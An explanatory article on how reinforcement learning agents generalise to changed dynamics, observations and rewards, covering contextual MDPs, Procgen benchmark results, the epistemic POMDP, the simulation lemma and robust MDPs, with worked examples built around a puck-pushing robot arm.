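# Generalisation to changed dynamics, observations and rewards in reinforcement learning

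## What can change between training and deployment?

Reinforcement learning is a type of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent picks an action, and its environment returns a new situation and a number, the reward. Over many repetitions, a learning algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. Agents trained this way play video games, move robot arms and control the magnetic fields that confine plasma in a fusion reactor. Much of the training for robots happens in simulators, because the algorithms need a huge number of trials and an exploring robot can damage itself or its surroundings.

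Conditions at deployment usually differ from those in training. The floor is more slippery than the simulated one, the camera hangs at another angle, or the user wants the parcel in another place. Performance then often drops, sometimes to nothing. Researchers who study generalisation in reinforcement learning want to know which differences an agent can withstand, and how to train agents that withstand more of them. It matters which differences they mean. In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) complain that researchers call a method "robust" after testing it against only a few particular changes.

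### A robot arm and a puck

One experiment can illustrate all the basic terms. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot arm to push a puck to a marked spot on a table, then ran the learned controller on a real arm.

The *state* is whatever one must know about the world to predict what happens next. For the arm, it consists of 52 numbers giving the positions and speeds of the joints, the position of the gripper, and the puck's position, orientation and motion. An *action* is seven numbers, the angles by which the joints should turn from their current positions. The *dynamics*, written $T(s' \mid s, a)$, are the probabilities that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to each next state $s'$. They depend on friction, mass and motor strength. The *reward* is 0 while the puck lies within 7 cm of the target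 and −1 otherwise. In simulation, an *episode* lasts 100 actions, roughly four seconds, and begins with a new puck position and a new target.

The agent's *policy* $\pi(a \mid s)$ is its rule for choosing actions. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards in an episode, usually with later rewards discounted:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gets a higher return by reaching the reward sooner. Without discounting, the arm's return is minus the number of steps the puck spends off target, so a return of −30 indicates a quick push and −100 means the puck never reached the target.

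The *value function* $V_\pi(s)$ is the return to expect from state $s$ onwards under policy $\pi$. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which many of the field's algorithms exploit:

$$V_\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s, a)\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V_\pi(s')\bigr]$$

In words, the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Suppose the arm is certain to receive a reward of −1 twice more and 0 after that. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the value of that state is −1 + 0.99 × (−1) = −1.99, and the value of the state one step earlier is −1 + 0.99 × (−1.99), or about −2.97. In every state, an optimal policy takes the action with the highest bracketed average.

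Peng and colleagues gave their policy the state with some noise added, using a motion-capture system to track the puck. Many robots have only a camera, so their policy must work from what the sensors deliver, which is given by an *observation function* $\phi$ of the state. A single image does not show how fast the puck is sliding, so the policy may need several frames, or a network with memory that summarises the history. A problem in which the agent has full access to the state is called a Markov decision process (MDP), and one in which it has only observations is called *partially observable*.

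### From one environment to a family of them

An MDP describes one environment, but generalisation involves at least two. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) addresses this by adding a static parameter called the *context*. The paper was motivated by websites, where visitors of different ages and incomes respond differently to the same page. A visitor's age, for example, does not change between clicks.

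Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, turned the idea into a general definition. A contextual MDP is a tuple

$$\mathcal{M} = \bigl(S, A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s_0 \mid c), p(c)\bigr)$$

with sets of states $S$, actions $A$, observations $O$ and contexts $C$. The context $c$ feeds into the reward $R$, the dynamics $T$, the observation function $\phi$ and the distribution of starting states $s_0$, while $p(c)$ states how often each context comes up. One condition makes $c$ a context and not just another part of the state: the dynamics give probability zero to any step that alters it. Fixing $c$ therefore picks out a single ordinary environment, and drawing a new $c$ at the start of each episode produces the family.

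For the puck, the context $c$ includes the 95 simulator parameters that Peng and colleagues randomised, among them the puck's mass (0.1 to 0.4 kg), its friction coefficient (0.1 to 5) and the height of the table (73 to 77 cm). It also includes a target, which they drew for each episode. Their policy received the target as an input but not the friction. The definition of Kirk and colleagues allows the agent to see only part of the context.

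Hiding the context can make a problem unsolvable for an agent without memory. Biedenkapp (2026), in *Contextual Intelligence The Next Leap for Reinforcement Learning*, gives a minimal example. Context and action are each 0 or 1, and the reward is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. If both contexts are equally likely, every fixed choice earns one half on average, however long the agent trains. Hidden friction causes a similar problem for the arm, since the right push on a sticky table overshoots on a slick one. Because of this problem, Irpan and Song (2019), in *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, propose that tests be designed so that there is a single policy that is optimal in every training and test environment. Random wall textures satisfy this rule. Hidden gravity breaks it for a policy that receives only the current positions and speeds.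 Showing the policy the context, or giving it the history from which it may infer the context, can fix this.

The requirement that context stay fixed within an episode is a simplification. Mráz and Biedenkapp (2026) point out in *Dynamic Context Scheduling* that payloads shift and actuators fatigue while a robot works. Even in the puck experiment, the sensor noise and the delay between actions varied from step to step. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts*, drop the requirement to handle cases such as a film recommender whose suggestions gradually change its users' behaviour. A fixed context is still a reasonable approximation for short episodes like the arm's, which last four seconds, and most of the literature relies on it.

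### Dynamics, observations, rewards

Take a policy that has finished training, put it in context $c$, and write the Bellman equation again with a subscript wherever the context can enter:

$$V_{\pi,c}(s) = \sum_a \pi\bigl(a \mid \phi_c(s)\bigr) \sum_{s'} T_c(s' \mid s,a)\,\bigl[R_c(s,a,s') + \gamma V_{\pi,c}(s')\bigr]$$

The subscript appears on three functions, $\phi$, $T$ and $R$, and each gives a different kind of change. (It also appears on $V$, but only because $V$ depends on the other three.)

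Suppose first that someone changes the friction. This changes $T_c$, and the resulting error spreads through the recursion to the value of every state from which the arm might push. The puck looks the same and should go to the same place, so the agent's perception and its knowledge of the reward remain good. But its expectations about the effect of a push are no longer accurate, and in general its policy also becomes worse. For example, a policy that Peng and colleagues trained on one fixed set of simulated physics failed in all ten of its trials on the real arm.

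Repainting the table changes only $\phi_c$. A push in a given state has the same effect and earns the same reward as before, and if the new images still reveal the state, the best action in each state is also the same. Any failure comes from the first factor of the equation, because the policy now receives an unfamiliar image and may choose the wrong action. In principle, translating the new images into old ones would fix this without any new practice at pushing. But if the table is painted the same colour as the puck, the images no longer reveal the state, and even the best possible policy does worse.

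Moving the target changes only $R_c$. Everything the agent has learned about physics and vision stays true, but its value function and any policy built for the old target are out of date. In *Contextualize Me*, Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues (2022) use an empty grid with a goal that moves from the agent's right to its left. The rewards for stepping left and right swap, but the agent moves as before. Peng and colleagues used the fact that the dynamics don't depend on the target in training. They took episodes in which the puck had missed its target, treated the place where it ended up as the target, and recomputed the rewards without having to correct the recorded motions. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) warns that actions which were optimal before a reward switch can mislead afterwards, especially in models trained to imitate high-scoring histories.

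| Change | Puck example | Term affected | Still valid | Out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics | new friction | $T_c$ | perception, reward | predicted effects of actions, values, usually the policy |
| Observation | repainted table | $\phi_c$, hence the policy's input | physics, reward, value of each state under the best policy | the link from image to state |
| Reward | moved target | $R_c$ | physics, perception | values, and any policy fixed on the old target |

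How a change is classified depends on what one counts as state. Wibowo and colleagues treat the colour of a table, if it stays constant through an episode, as part of the starting state, and count only things like the camera's position as part of the observation mechanism. Kirk and colleagues count changes to the colours of objects as variation in the observation function, which is the more common usage. Wibowo and colleagues also list two other sources of change: the distribution of starting states, and the hardware or numerical precision used to run a policy.

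An agent also can't always tell from its sensors what has changed. Wibowo and colleagues imagine an agent that starts on the left with probability 0.7 and has an accurate camera. If that probability changes to 0.3 and the camera image is mirrored, the agent still sees "left" 70% of the time, and its observations look normal until it moves.

A policy that tolerates one change may not tolerate another. Wibowo and colleagues cite a published benchmark in which a policy for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, earned a return of 5,751 in undisturbed tests. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 cut the return to 901 when added to the observations, and to 3,790 when added to the actions, which amounts to a change in dynamics. Noise of the same size may not be equally severe in both cases, so the comparison does not prove that observation changes are worse in general, but it does show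 that a single robustness score would hide large differences. Researchers have also studied changes in observations more than the other two. Of the 55 test environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 29 varied the observations, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Ten varied only the observations, one varied only the dynamics, and none varied only the reward.

### What the agent may do about it

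Test results also depend on how much practice the agent is allowed in the new environment. In *zero-shot* use, it must perform in its first episode, without any updates to its network's weights. Kirk and colleagues argue that this case matters because current algorithms are often too slow or too dangerous to learn during deployment, and because, where safety inspectors must verify a policy, each later update would require another expensive inspection.

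Zero-shot use allows *adaptation within an episode*. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, the policy may depend on the whole history of the episode, so an arm with memory can nudge the puck, observe how far it slides and push harder next time, all with frozen weights. (Wibowo and colleagues call this adaptation, and others call it generalisation.) In *further training*, the agent collects experience in the new environment and a learning algorithm updates its weights. Success after an hour of further training is not evidence of zero-shot generalisation, though it is often what papers on "transfer" mean by the term.

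### Inside and outside the training range

The distance between the new context and the training contexts also matters. If the arm has trained with friction between 0.1 and 5, a test at 3 requires *interpolation* and a test at 8 requires *extrapolation*. In *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, Jeen (2024) tested both with simulated robots, training at 0.5 and 1.5 times the normal mass and damping, then testing at 1.0 times (interpolation) and 2.0 times (extrapolation).

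When several parameters vary, a test can fall between interpolation and extrapolation. Kirk and colleagues describe an agent that trains either with friction between 0.5 and 1 and gravity fixed at 1, or with gravity between 0.5 and 1 and friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines two values that the agent has seen only separately, which they call combinatorial interpolation. A test with friction at 1.1 and gravity at 1.5 lies outside the training range, and they see no reason to expect a standard method to handle it. Parameters without a natural order, such as a choice among table patterns, can't be interpolated, and Kirk and colleagues rank extrapolation to unseen values of these as the hardest case.

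Transfer from simulation to a real machine can be interpolation in every parameter the researchers listed and extrapolation in the rest. The real puck weighed about 0.2 kg, well inside the simulated range. But when Peng and colleagues sent identical commands to the simulated and the real arm, the joints followed clearly different paths, and there is no guarantee that any setting of the 95 parameters reproduces the real arm.

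### The generalisation gap

The usual measure of what an agent loses is the *generalisation gap*. Irpan and Song define it for training environments sampled at random from the same family as the test environments. Kirk and colleagues allow any two sets of contexts:

$$\text{GenGap}(\pi) = \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{train}}}) - \mathbf{R}(\pi, \mathcal{M}|_{C_{\text{test}}})$$

Here $\mathbf{R}$ is the expected return, averaged over the contexts in the set. An arm that averages −20 in training and −45 in testing has a gap of 25.

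The measure has two defects. First, a policy that acts at random is likely to score the same everywhere, so its gap is about zero. An arm that never touches the puck earns −100 on both the training and test tables, which this measure counts as perfect generalisation. Second, the gap assumes that rewards are defined the same way in training and testing. If a puck counts as on target within 14 cm in testing but only within 7 cm in training, identical pushes earn a higher return in testing, and the gap shrinks or turns negative even though the agent has not improved.

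Kirk and colleagues therefore recommend judging methods primarily by their return in the test environments, with the gap as a supplement. They see a use for the gap when deployment conditions are untested. Suppose a second arm averages −50 in training and −55 in testing. It does worse than the first in both, but its gap is only 5, and someone about to deploy an arm under untested conditions might prefer it because its performance is easier to predict. That preference assumes that a small gap on one set of test contexts will stay small on the next, which the gap alone cannot establish.

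## Why does an agent that masters its training environments fail in new ones?

An agent trained on a limited number of environments can fail in a new one from the same source, even when nobody has deliberately changed the physics, the camera or the goal. Researchers usually study this with video games that have randomly generated levels, because they can choose how many levels the agent trains on and then test it on new ones.

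### How many levels an agent needs

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built a game called CoinRun for this purpose. A character starts at the far left of a level and must get past obstacles, some of them moving, to reach a coin at the far right, which gives the only reward. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and one on an unlimited supply, for 256 million steps each. The learning algorithm was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. It remains the usual choice in this line of work. With an image-processing network called Impala, also still standard, the agents solved these shares of levels:

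| Training levels | Solved in training | Solved in testing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 1,000 | 97.7% | 84.8% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

In a game where the agent must reach a coin, an agent that was nearly perfect on its 100 training levels failed a third of the new ones. The coin is always at the far right, so the scores can't distinguish an agent that seeks coins from one that just runs right. Other games need more training levels to close the gap between training and testing. In a maze game where the agent sees only the nearby cells, an agent trained on 16,000 levels scored 99.2% in training and 87.5% in testing, and the gap closed only at about 128,000 levels.

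This failure looks like overfitting in image classification, and the usual remedies helped, such as penalising large network weights or covering random patches of the image. But making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of them, so poor image recognition may not be the whole problem.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to the 16 games of the Procgen benchmark. Agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the generalisation gap. In a separate test, agents trained on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in classic Atari games. They became competent at the first several levels, but when the order was random, their performance showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

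Training on many sets of levels takes a lot of compute, so Cobbe and colleagues recommended a fixed protocol. On the easy setting, which most later papers use, an agent trains on 200 levels for 25 million steps and then plays levels from the full range. On the hard setting, it trains on 500 levels, by default for 200 million steps. To average across games, they rescale each score so that 0 is what a policy can achieve without seeing the screen and 1 is roughly the best possible.

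### Procgen in 2026

The gap between training and test scores at 200 levels has since narrowed but not closed. *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization* (Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues, 2026) reports training scores of about 0.9 in most configurations. The best test score was 0.527 with the Impala network and 0.674 with Impoola, a variant that averages image features over all positions before passing them to the policy. Impoola reached its best score with images of 112 × 112 pixels instead of the usual 64 × 64. The largest gains came in games with small or distant objects, so part of the earlier failure was due to images too coarse to show those objects clearly.

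In *Improving Generalization on the ProcGen Benchmark with Simple Architectural Changes and Scale*, Jesson and Jiang (2024) had already raised a test score from 0.43 to 0.70 by giving a larger network the last 16 frames instead of one. They used a different learning algorithm and averaged returns differently, so comparing 0.70 with 0.674 doesn't establish which approach is better.

These averages also hide games in which almost nothing transfers. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) compared trained agents with a player that presses buttons at random. In Heist, where the player collects keys to reach a gem in a maze, PPO agents averaged 6.94 on their training levels after 25 million steps. On new levels they averaged 3.00, compared with 3.15 for random play.

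### The image-guessing game

Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that reinforcement learning has a difficulty of its own, on top of the mistakes any learner makes with unfamiliar images. Their main example is close to ordinary image classification. The agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and must say which of ten types it is. A correct guess ends the episode with a reward of 0. A wrong guess gives −1, and the agent must guess again about the same picture, up to 20 guesses in total.

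The best policy on the training pictures is to name the correct label immediately. This policy is deterministic and needs no memory, and a standard algorithm (a deep Q-network, which learns the value of each action) finds it. On a new picture, the agent's first guess will sometimes be wrong. The picture stays the same after a wrong guess, so the policy, which depends only on the picture, repeats that answer until time runs out. Training doesn't discourage this, because an agent that has mastered the training pictures never needs a second guess.

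A small calculation shows how much this can lower the return. Suppose that, given everything in the training set, a new picture is a T-shirt with probability 0.6, a coat with probability 0.3 and a dress with probability 0.1. An agent that always answers "T-shirt" has an expected return of 0.4 × (−20) = −8. An agent that tries the three labels in order of probability has an expected return of 0.3 × (−1) + 0.1 × (−2) = −0.5. Training does not favour the second agent, because both score a perfect 0 on the training pictures.

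An agent without memory can't work through a list, but it can still avoid getting stuck by guessing at random. Ghosh and colleagues derive the best probabilities for the case without discounting or a time limit:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \sqrt{p(y \mid x, D)}$$

Here $x$ is the picture, $y$ a label and $D$ the training data. In the example, the agent should guess "T-shirt" about 47% of the time, "coat" 33% and "dress" 19%, and it will make about 1.7 wrong guesses on average. If it had only one guess, it should always choose the most likely label, as an ordinary classifier does. The best strategies differ because a reinforcement learning agent faces the consequences of a mistake and has a chance to correct it.

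In the experiment, which used 10,000 training pictures, the deep Q-network did worse on test pictures than two variants that performed equally well in training. One variant guessed at random after a first mistake, and the other eliminated labels in order.

### A hidden environment

The guessing game is fully observable, since each picture determines its label. But the agent doesn't know the rule that connects pictures to labels, and many rules fit the training pictures but give different labels to new ones. Ghosh and colleagues treat each such rule as a candidate environment $M$ with probability $P(M \mid D)$ given the training data $D$. In Procgen, one candidate would specify how every possible level works.

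For the agent, a test episode is then equivalent to one in which somebody draws $M$ from this distribution and doesn't reveal it. The agent observes the ordinary state $s$, while the full state is the pair $(M, s)$. They call this partially observable problem the *epistemic POMDP*, "epistemic" because the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. If the probabilities assigned before training were right, the expected test return of any policy is its average over the candidates:

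$$J_{\text{test}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{M \sim P(M \mid D)}\bigl[J_M(\pi)\bigr]$$

Training return can't replace this average, because it measures the policy only in levels where all the candidates agree. In the first section's example of a hidden context, memory helped because the designers had withheld information. Here the agent may need memory even when it sees the whole context, because it has not learned what the context implies.

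An agent can also do badly by following the best policy for the most likely environment. The paper's proofs include a case with two equally likely environments and three actions. The first action earns 1 in environment A and −2 in environment B, the second does the reverse, and the third earns 0 in both. An agent that knew its environment would never choose the third action. But an agent that doesn't know, and has no memory, would lose an average of 0.5 per step with either of the first two actions, so the third is its best choice. An agent with memory can do better by trying one of the risky actions once and switching to the other if it loses.

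This argument may explain why random actions helped in CoinRun. But a fixed amount of randomness is not a general solution, because an agent should act decisively in familiar levels and experiment in levels where it is unsure. Ghosh and colleagues prove that generic methods for adding randomness can fall arbitrarily far short of the best policy.

### Do real agents repeat their mistakes?

A maze-solving agent with a full map could fail in the same way as the guesser. In an example from *Why generalization in RL is difficult* (Ghosh, 2021), the agent runs into a wall or doubles back, returns to a position it has already seen, and repeats the wrong move.

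To counter this, Ghosh and colleagues trained four PPO policies together, each on a different random resampling of the 200 training levels, with a penalty for disagreeing with a combined policy. The combined policy gives substantial probability to any action that at least one of the four favours, so where they differ it spreads its probability across several actions. This method, LEEP, beat PPO on new levels in three of the four Procgen games tested (Maze, Heist and Dodgeball) and matched it in BigFish. With only 50 maze levels, PPO's test return fell during training to below that of the untrained policy, while LEEP avoided the decline. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate all the environments consistent with the data. LEEP also has no memory, so it cannot rule out options that have already failed.

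Keshari provides more direct but weaker evidence. A PPO policy assigns a probability to each of 15 buttons, and the agent can either draw a button at random from these probabilities or always press the most likely one. On new levels of Miner, a digging game, drawing at random earned 5.93. Always pressing the most likely button earned 0.60, less than the 1.17 from pressing all buttons with equal probability. Keshari suggests that repeated mistakes caused the low score, but didn't isolate this cause. In FruitBot, always pressing the most likely button did better than drawing from the policy's probabilities. In Heist, it scored below random play even on the training levels, where unfamiliarity can't be the reason. These agents had also trained for only 8 million steps, about a third of the usual number.

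### What the agent never visited

A reinforcement learning agent sees only the states its own actions lead to, unlike a classifier, whose training pictures come from the researcher. Once the agent has found a good route through each training level, it rarely sees anything off that route.

In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) distinguish tests that start in *reachable* states from tests that start in *unreachable* ones. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions has a nonzero chance of leading to it from a training start. An agent could visit all such states during training, so it could pass the first kind of test by memorising the best action in each, which they say hardly counts as generalisation. A level with a new background colour is unreachable because no action can change the background.

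Exploring states that are reachable in training can help an agent even in states that are not. In one example, the agent must walk to the centre of a cross-shaped grid. Each of the four training levels has its own background colour and starting place. On the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right action, so the agent may learn "on red, go down" without learning where the goal is. If it explores the other arms of the cross first, it sees each colour with every correct action, and colour alone no longer predicts what to do.

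Explore-Go therefore begins each training episode with a random number of steps in which a separate policy explores and ignores the reward. PPO then takes over and learns only from the steps that follow. In the cross-shaped grid, plain PPO failed on new colours and PPO with Explore-Go succeeded. Weltevrede and colleagues also report better generalisation on Procgen. The method can't correct for a misleading pattern that holds in every reachable state, because more exploration won't find any exceptions to it.

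Poor exploration may also limit how much a better network helps. When Jesson and Jiang gave PPO several frames and a network that processes them over time, it did not improve as their own algorithm had, and it got worse in some games. They suspect that PPO, which explores less systematically than their algorithm, gathers too little new information to use the extra capacity, but they did not test this explanation separately.

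### Similar environments can still be hard

One might hope that none of this matters when the environments are similar enough. A classical result, the simulation lemma, supports that hope for very small differences. Scale returns to lie between 0 and 1, and let episodes last $H$ steps. If two environments' rewards differ by at most $\xi_r$ for every state and action, and their transition probabilities by at most $\xi_T$ (in total variation, the largest difference in the probability of any event), then for any policy

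$$|V_{M_1}(\pi) - V_{M_2}(\pi)| \le H\,(\xi_r + \xi_T)$$

If two environments have identical dynamics and their rewards differ by at most 0.0001 per step, a policy's return over 100 steps differs between them by at most 0.01. If the rewards differ by up to 0.01 per step, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing.

Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021), in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?*, prove that learning can indeed become intractable at that point. They construct families of environments with the same states, actions and deterministic dynamics, whose rewards differ by an amount on the order of $1/H$. Each environment is easy to solve by itself, and one policy achieves the best possible return from the start in all of them. The learner may even query any state directly, without having to travel there. It still needs on the order of

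$$\min\{|A|^H, 2^d\}$$

queries to find a policy whose average return is within ¼ of the best in a simple class, where $|A|$ is the number of actions and $d$ the number of features that describe a state and action. With two actions, 50 steps and at least 50 features, that is about $10^{15}$ queries. Solving one environment doesn't help much, because the solution that is easy to find there need not be the one that works everywhere. They prove a similar result for environments with the same rewards and slightly different dynamics.

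Irpan and Song's condition for fair tests requires a single policy to be optimal in every environment. If this holds only from the starting state, it therefore does not guarantee efficient learning. Malik and colleagues show that a stronger condition is enough in what they call a toy setting, where the environments share deterministic dynamics and one policy is nearly optimal from *every* state. Their algorithm can then choose actions one at a time by averaging each action's estimated value over sampled environments, and the amount of data it needs no longer grows exponentially.

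The hardness result concerns the worst case, so typical families may be easier, and in CoinRun a few thousand levels were enough. But the result rules out a method that works efficiently on every family of similar environments, so any successful method must exploit further structure that its environments share. Domain randomisation, for instance, relies on the real machine behaving enough like the simulated ones, and methods that reuse knowledge under a new reward usually rely on the dynamics staying the same.

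## How much does an error in the dynamics cost, and can training for the worst case limit it?

The simulation lemma in the previous section covered episodes of a fixed length. Its discounted version bounds how much a small error in the dynamics can change a policy's value, and the proof takes only a few lines.

### The simulation lemma

Suppose a fixed policy is run in both a simulator and the real system, with rewards between 0 and 1. Let $\epsilon_R$ be the largest error in the simulator's expected rewards, and let $\epsilon_T$ be the largest L1 error in its transition probabilities. The L1 error is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all next states. If it is 0.01, the simulator puts 0.005 of the probability on the wrong next states.

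Write $R$ for the real system's expected reward in each state under this policy, $P$ for its matrix of transition probabilities, and $\hat R$ and $\hat P$ for the simulator's versions. The Bellman equation is then $V = R + \gamma P V$ for the real system and $\hat V = \hat R + \gamma \hat P \hat V$ for the simulator. Subtracting the two, with $\gamma \hat P V$ added and taken away again, gives

$$V - \hat V = (R - \hat R) + \gamma (P - \hat P)V + \gamma \hat P (V - \hat V)$$

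Let $\Delta$ be the largest gap between $V$ and $\hat V$ in any state. The first term is at most $\epsilon_R$. In the second, a share $\epsilon_T/2$ of the probability goes to the wrong next states, and two states can differ in value by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is what earning 1 forever is worth. The third is $\gamma$ times an average of gaps, so it is at most $\gamma\Delta$. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \epsilon_R + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)} + \gamma\Delta \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \Delta \le \frac{\epsilon_R}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_T}{2(1-\gamma)^2}$$

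With $\gamma = 0.99$, perfect rewards and $\epsilon_T = 0.01$, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / (2 × 0.0001) = 49.5. The largest possible value is 100, so the bound allows an error of about half that. An error of 0.01 in the rewards could change the value by at most 1. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that the error in the dynamics is multiplied by the square of the effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$. For the reward error, the factor is just the horizon.

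### Why the bound is loose

The proof counts some errors more than once. It lets another 0.005 of the probability go astray at every step, as if all of it were still on course, and over a long horizon the total exceeds 1. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, instead track how much probability the two environments still share. At least a fraction $\kappa = 1-\epsilon_T/2$ of it survives each step, so at least $\kappa^t$ is left after $t$ steps. They obtain a bound that can be written as

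$$\Delta \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \bigl[1 - (1-\epsilon_R)\,\kappa^t\bigr]$$

which is 33.1 in the example. At $\epsilon_T = 0.03$ the older bound is 148.5, more than the maximum value, and the new one is 59.8.

This bound is the lowest possible in general, because Lobel and Parr construct a pair of environments that reaches it. Their example is like a walking robot that earns 1 for every step it stays upright. In the simulator it never falls, so its value is 100. In reality it falls on 0.5% of steps and can't get up, so its value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.995) = 66.9.

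Most errors do less damage than the bound allows, because it assumes that every step the simulator gets wrong leads from the best state to the worst. If a simulator misplaces a puck by a centimetre and the arm can correct this with its next push, the two positions have almost the same value and the error does little harm. L1 distance is also a poor measure of error in physical motion. Two deterministic simulators that place the puck very slightly apart have an L1 error of 2, the largest possible, because each gives the other's outcome a probability of zero. Even the improved bound is then 99 out of 100. The lemma therefore explains how errors compound, but it is rarely useful for predicting how much harm they will do for a particular robot.

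### Why optimisation finds the errors

So far the policy was fixed. In practice an algorithm searches for the policy that does best in the simulator, and this makes matters worse. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy in reality and $\hat\pi$ the best one in the simulator. Lobel and Parr split the loss from using $\hat\pi$ into three parts:

$$V^{\pi^*} - V^{\hat\pi} = (V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\pi^*}) + (\hat V^{\pi^*} - \hat V^{\hat\pi}) + (\hat V^{\hat\pi} - V^{\hat\pi})$$

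The middle part is never positive, since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy in the simulator. The other two are the amount by which the simulator underestimates the value of the policy that is best under the true dynamics and the amount by which it overestimates the value of $\hat\pi$. The bound for a fixed policy applies to each, so the loss is at most twice that bound, or 66.2 in the example.

The search also favours policies whose value the simulator overestimates. Suppose that 100 policies are all truly worth 50, and that the simulator's estimate of each has an independent error spread evenly between −10 and 10. The estimates are right on average, but the highest will be about 59.8, even though that policy is truly worth 50. Training a large neural network for millions of steps searches over far more than 100 policies.

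Checking the simulator against recorded data doesn't fully solve this, because the simulator may be accurate wherever engineers have tested it but wrong in states that an optimised policy reaches. A second version of the lemma in the model-based survey accounts for this by adding a term for how much the new policy differs from the one that collected the data.

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, remark that deep networks are very good at exploiting regularities in a simulator. They used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO, to train three policies for a simulated one-legged hopper, one for each torso mass of 3, 6 and 9. Each policy did well near its own mass, but the hopper fell over when the mass was even slightly different. This shows that the policies were brittle, but not that they exploited an error in the simulator, because a simulator with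 a mass of 6 is accurate for a hopper with that mass.

### Planning against an opponent

A *robust Markov decision process* replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ of possible ones. The agent chooses a policy, an imaginary adversary then picks the member of $\mathcal{P}$ that is worst for that policy, and the agent looks for the policy with the best guaranteed return:

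$$\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\Bigl[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Bigr]$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, dates the idea of optimising for the worst-case dynamics to 1973. In 2005, Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed how to solve such problems with dynamic programming. Engineers usually build the set of possible dynamics, $\mathcal{P}$, by estimating the transition probabilities from data and including all those within some distance of the estimate. If $\mathcal{P}$ contains the true dynamics with probability 95%, the robust policy's value under the true dynamics is at least its worst-case value over $\mathcal{P}$ with at least that probability.

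The standard method assumes that the adversary may choose separately for each state and action. This assumption is called *rectangularity*, because the uncertainty set is then a product of separate sets $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$, just as a rectangle is the product of two intervals. The robust Bellman equation is

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,\bigl[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\bigr]$$

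An algorithm can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and each pass multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$.

In the walking robot example, suppose the uncertainty set allows an L1 error of 0.01 in what happens after a fast step. In the worst case, the robot falls on 0.5% of fast steps, so fast walking has a robust value of 66.9. Suppose the robot can also take a slow step, which earns only 0.7 but is known never to cause a fall. Slow walking is worth 70, so the robust policy is to walk slowly. The optimal policy in the simulator is to walk fast, which is worth 100 there.

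### One floor, one friction

Rectangularity is often physically unrealistic. A table has one friction coefficient, so a puck that slides easily in one place slides easily everywhere. But a rectangular adversary can make the table sticky where the puck might stop short and slippery where it might overshoot, in the same episode. *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs* (2026) notes that the rectangularity assumption can produce overly conservative policies.

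An example from Grand-Clément shows why it is hard to give up. An unknown number $p$ between 0 and 1 affects two states, and an episode lasts one step. In state A, the agent's best action earns $1-p$ on average. In state B, the agent can take 0 for certain or gamble and earn $2p-1$ on average. If the episode always starts in B, the worst case for the gamble is $p = 0$, so the agent should decline it. But suppose the episode starts in A or B with equal probability. An agent that always declines can average as little as 0, because at $p = 1$ it earns 0 in both states. An agent that gambles half the time in B averages 0.25 whatever $p$ is, because a change in $p$ raises its average earnings in one state by as much as it lowers them in the other. The right action in B therefore depends on where the episode might have started. A Bellman equation can't express this, because it assigns each state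 a value without regard to the others.

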